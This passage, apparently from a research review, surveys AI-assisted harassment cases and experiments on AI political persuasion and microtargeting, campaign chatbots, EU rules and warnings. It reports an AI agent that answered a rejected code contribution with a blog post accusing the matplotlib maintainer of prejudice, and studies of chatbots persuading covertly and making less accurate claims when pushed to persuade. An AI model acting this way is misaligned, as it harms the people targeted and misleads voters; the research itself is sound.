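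Marchal and colleagues recorded no tailoring in their 16 harassment entries, and only a few tailored cases have come to light since. The clearest is that of James Florence, who pleaded guilty to cyberstalking more than half a dozen women in Massachusetts between 2008 and 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Who Cyberstalked More Than a Half Dozen Women*. A Guardian report reproduced in the AI Incident Database says he gave chatbots one woman's home address, date of birth and family details so that they could impersonate her in sexual conversations with strangers. It says one chatbot invited people to come over, and strangers pulled into her driveway. The Justice Department has announced other guilty pleas for cyberstalking with AI-generated images, including Joshua Stilman's, but those cases concern fake images more than tailored text.

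A much larger campaign has targeted critics of the Chinese government. In February 2026, OpenAI described a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who used the model to edit progress reports on "cyber special operations". According to these reports, operators had spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian and used more than 50 fake accounts against one pro-Taiwan user, who also received terrorist images by direct message. The reports also mention 300 operators in a single province and the use of locally run AI models to profile targets and create content.

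OpenAI found online activity that matched several of these claims, but the posts did not appear to come from its models, so it is unclear how much of the abuse any model wrote. The user also reported that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 got more than 300 shares or comments. Such low engagement would be a failure for propaganda, but abuse can hurt its victim even if nobody else reads it. Some of the reports claimed that dissidents had posted less or given up entirely, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

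OpenAI's June 2026 threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes a more direct attempt at harassment. Accounts that probably originated in China asked ChatGPT for public information about Li Ying, a dissident known online as Teacher Li, and then for short comments insulting him. The model refused to write personal attacks on him.

In one case from February 2026, it is unclear whether a person intended any harassment. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting software matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent, a model that can act on its own. Willison (2026) reported that the agent responded with a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's anonymous operator later called the project a social experiment, according to a copy of Shambaugh's follow-up on Longterm Wiki, but did not explain why the agent kept running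 for six days after the post. If the operator never asked for the attack, it falls outside Marchal and colleagues' definition of misuse, which requires deliberate use by a person.

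## Political microtargeting with AI

A fraudster wants a click or a payment, while a political campaign usually wants to change an opinion or win a vote. The argument that AI makes microtargeting dangerous has three premises:

1. A model can write a fitting message for each voter.
2. A fitting message persuades more than the best single message.
3. Voters will receive the message and pay attention to it.

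Few people dispute the first premise, since models can tailor text for a few cents. Experiments give much less support to the other two.

The second premise sets a high standard because a campaign that knows nothing about individual voters can still test several messages and send everyone the most effective one. Personal data are useful only if they improve on that result.

### Findings before 2025

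Early studies had conflicting results. Simchon and colleagues (2024) found that political ads were more persuasive when they matched the reader's personality. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 tailor political messages to data about the reader and found them no more persuasive than a strong generic message.

Part of the disagreement may come from what targeted messages are compared with. A message that suits its reader can outperform one written for somebody else without outperforming a good generic message. In the first of the two charity experiments by Caffier and colleagues, for example, appeals written for the wrong kind of reader raised less money, but appeals written for the right kind did not raise significantly more than generic ones.

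### The largest test

The largest test of the second premise is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues. It consists of three experiments in Britain, whose samples total 76,977. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models, and rated it again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion, in percentage points (pp), between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

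They gave the models personal data in three ways:

- **In the instructions.** The model saw the participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it.
- **In training.** The researchers trained models on earlier conversations together with the participants' ratings, explanations and nine further facts, such as age, gender and party.
- **In choosing replies.** A second model used the same kinds of data to predict which of several draft replies would persuade this participant most, and the chatbot sent that one.

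On average, personal data added 0.43 pp, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 pp in any of the experiments. For scale, a model whose only instruction was to be as persuasive as it could shifted opinion by 8.34 pp. Several other changes made more difference than personal data:

| Change | Extra persuasion |
| --- | --- |
| Personal data about the participant | 0.43 pp |
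| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 pp |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 pp |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 pp |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 pp |

Poor data is unlikely to explain the small gain. The models had each participant's opinion on the exact issue and their reasons for it, which is more than most campaigns know about a voter.

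Hackenburg and colleagues think that information accounts for most of the persuasive effect. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 percentage points more persuasion, and a profile of the listener adds no facts about housing or immigration. But the number of claims may matter less than this suggests. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that, in experiments on conspiracy beliefs, telling the model to be concise cut the number of claims by about a third without detectably weakening the effect. Only telling the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument made a clear difference.

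### Conversations that adapt without a profile

The chatbots without personal data still adapted to the participants. For example, a woman who says she opposes a tax because she runs a small shop gives the chatbot information that a profile might have predicted. The 0.43 pp figure therefore measures only the added effect of giving personal data in advance to a chatbot that already adapts during the conversation. The total effect of tailoring an argument to a person could be larger.

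Conversations have an advantage over 200-word messages, but it is unclear how much of it comes from adapting to the person, because conversations also last longer and have room for more claims. To separate these effects, researchers would need a chatbot that made the same claims at the same length while ignoring what the person said.

Two findings cast doubt on the idea that adaptation is the main source of persuasion. Single messages cannot adapt, so they should benefit most from personal data, but Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain from using it in them. Argyle and colleagues found no evidence that either microtargeting or interaction with the AI persuaded much more than a single generic message.

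The other reason comes from comparisons with people, who can also adapt. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), models competed with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The models moved opinions about 5 points further, according to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). The models' advantage disappeared when researchers limited the length and speed of their replies, according to *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*. This suggests that the models won by supplying more material faster, not by understanding their partners better.

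### GPT-4 against human debaters

People who give personal data more weight often cite Salvi and colleagues (2025), who had participants debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had demographic data about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human in roughly two-thirds of debates, excluding ties. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) cites the result as a sign of how powerful personalisation can be in dialogue.

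But this compares a model that has data with a human, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of the model. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. Salvi and colleagues did test GPT-4 without the data, and its lead over humans was smaller and not statistically significant. This doesn't establish that personalisation helped, because a significant result beside a non-significant one doesn't show that the two differ. The samples were also small. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) lists 300 participants for each version of GPT-4, and a study of that size could easily miss a gain of half a point or overstate it. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments deserve more weight because they were large enough to detect a big gain from personal data and didn't find one.

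The meta-analysis found almost no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. It provides little evidence about tailoring, because only one of its 12 comparisons, from Salvi and colleagues, involved a personalised AI.

### Advertisements and charity appeals

Research outside politics also supports tailoring less than it first appears to. Meguellati and colleagues had a model and human experts write ads for people with particular personality traits. Participants preferred the model's ads 51.1% of the time, a statistical tie. The experiment shows that a model can replace an expert in writing tailored ads, but it can't show whether the tailoring helped because it included no generic ads.

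Caffier and colleagues compared personalised appeals with generic ones, and in their second experiment people gave more to the personalised ones. Participants could give away a bonus of ten cents, and they gave 13.7% of it to the average personalised post and 11.1% to the average generic one, a difference of about a quarter of a cent.

These averages combine posts by GPT-4.5 with posts by people, who in this experiment wrote for readers like themselves. The GPT-4.5 posts came from the first experiment, which found no significant gain. Participants also rated the model's personalised and generic posts as almost equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7). The human writers may therefore account for much of the gain, although the experiment did not establish a difference between the two kinds of writer.

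### Whether voters pay attention

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) separate persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message and then accept it. Most experiments test only acceptance, because they pay participants to read or chat.

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

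Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

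The experiment is strong evidence against the third premise, at least for chatbots that wait for politics to come up. It is less informative about the second premise. Kalla did not compare tailored with generic arguments, and the covert effect could be small because the topic seldom came up, the arguments were weak, or both.

### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns can use AI to start conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported in October 2026 that a growing number of American campaigns were texting voters with chatbots. Campaigns load the chatbots with approved material, and the chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about and are sometimes used to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used the chatbots although he described himself as "personally pretty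 against AI", and saw the texts as another way to make people feel heard.

Such a chatbot can persuade only the voters who reply. Few may want to: 虎嗅网's summary says that only 73 of 8,000 people (0.9%) were willing to talk about politics with an AI. The average gain from tailoring, across everyone a campaign contacts, is

r_t × e_t − r_g × e_g

Here r is the share of voters who take part in a conversation, e is the average shift among those who do, and t and g stand for tailored and generic outreach. Suppose 0.9% take part and a generic conversation shifts them by an average of 8.34 percentage points (pp). The average shift among all voters contacted is then about 0.08 pp. If personal data add 0.43 pp to the effect of each conversation and do not affect who replies, they raise that average by only 0.004 pp.

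Personal data could be much more useful for getting replies. If a tailored opening text doubled the share of people who take part, the gain would be about 0.084 percentage points, roughly 21 times as much. This is speculative, but the phishing experiments suggest that tailoring can get people's attention. Persuasion experiments with paid participants cannot test whether it gets more people to reply.

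Election results can't show whether the chatbots worked either. Campaigns choose where to use them, so races with chatbots differ from races without them in other ways, and both sides may use them. Ballots are secret, so nobody can compare the votes of people who chatted with those of people who did not. Parsi was a Democrat in a strongly Republican state, so a defeat there would not show whether his texts worked. To measure the effect, a campaign would have to choose at random which voters to text, then survey both those it texted and those it did not.

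Tadepalli argues that persuasion in studies has not translated into persuasion in the real world, because there is no evidence of it there. The lack of evidence is a reasonable argument against very large effects, but small ones could easily go unnoticed.

### Remaining reasons for concern

**AI persuasion can be powerful without tailoring.** Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign ads. Smithsonian Magazine reports that chatbots moved voters' ratings of candidates by about ten points on average in experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on behaviour. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment,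 between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Even small average shifts could matter in a close election if a campaign reached enough people. A campaign could achieve most of this persuasion with a generic chatbot, so limits on personal data would not prevent it.

**Better data might make tailoring more effective.** In the headset experiment by Wei and colleagues, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of the 47 conversations in which it received their heart rate and pupil size, and in 12 of the 46 in which it did not. However, the experiment had only 24 participants. The chatbot that received the signals was also instructed to infer the person's emotional state and choose a suitable tone, so the instructions could explain some of the difference.

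**People may come to trust a chatbot over years.** Kalla's eight-week study is the best evidence so far on longer use, and its results are reassuring. But a chatbot that someone relies on for company or advice might have more influence, especially if it raised political topics itself.

**Some harms of microtargeting occur even if the message persuades no one.** A campaign that collects data about a voter's health or religion invades that person's privacy. A chatbot that records what voters care about adds to such profiles with every reply. Private messages also let a campaign make incompatible promises to different groups, and opponents can't correct a false claim they never see. AI-written messages may contain false claims because persuasive models are not always accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to supply facts and evidence, its share of accurate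 claims fell from 78% to 62%.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research ignores whether people regard such outreach as legitimate. They examine this in an experiment in the United States and Britain, and their subtitle refers to penalties for both persuasion and the use of AI. A campaign might therefore lose goodwill among the many people it contacts while persuading only a few.

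### Rules and defences

Companies that provide models can forbid campaign use, train their models to refuse it and ban accounts. Refusals can work when the content is plainly false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 refused almost all requests to promote conspiracy theories, although several other models complied. Requests for ordinary campaign messages are harder to police because, like requests for phishing emails, they can look harmless.

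Campaigns can also avoid a provider's rules by running their own model. Hackenburg and colleagues added a second model to a small open one, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose its most persuasive replies. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 percentage points to 9, at least matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Under EU Regulation 2024/900, a sender may use personal data to target online political ads only if it collected the data from the person concerned and has their explicit, separate consent. The regulation also bans profiling based on sensitive data, such as ethnicity or political opinions. These rules directly address the harm to privacy, and the labels required on political ads make secret targeting harder. The rules would do little to make AI less persuasive, because having personal data beforehand adds so little to its persuasiveness. A chatbot that starts without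 a profile and adapts to what the voter says would probably fall outside the restriction on targeting.

Warnings can make people less easily persuaded by AI. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. All participants then talked to a model that tried to change their mind about a political issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in opinion by 48.1%, with no significant loss of trust in generative AI. Also telling participants which side the model would argue for made no significant difference.

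The size of the reduction is less certain than the 95% interval of 36.8% to 59.5% suggests. Measured in points, the average reduction was 2.06, about a quarter of the average change of 8.42 without a warning. The percentage and point calculations weight the topics and experiments differently.

Warnings may also work less well for factual beliefs. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs. That warning mentioned only the AI's intent to persuade, whereas Orchinik and Rand also warned that the information might be biased.

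Orchinik and Rand's participants saw the warning just before the conversation. A campaign has little reason to show voters one, so a law or the messaging platform would probably have to require it.
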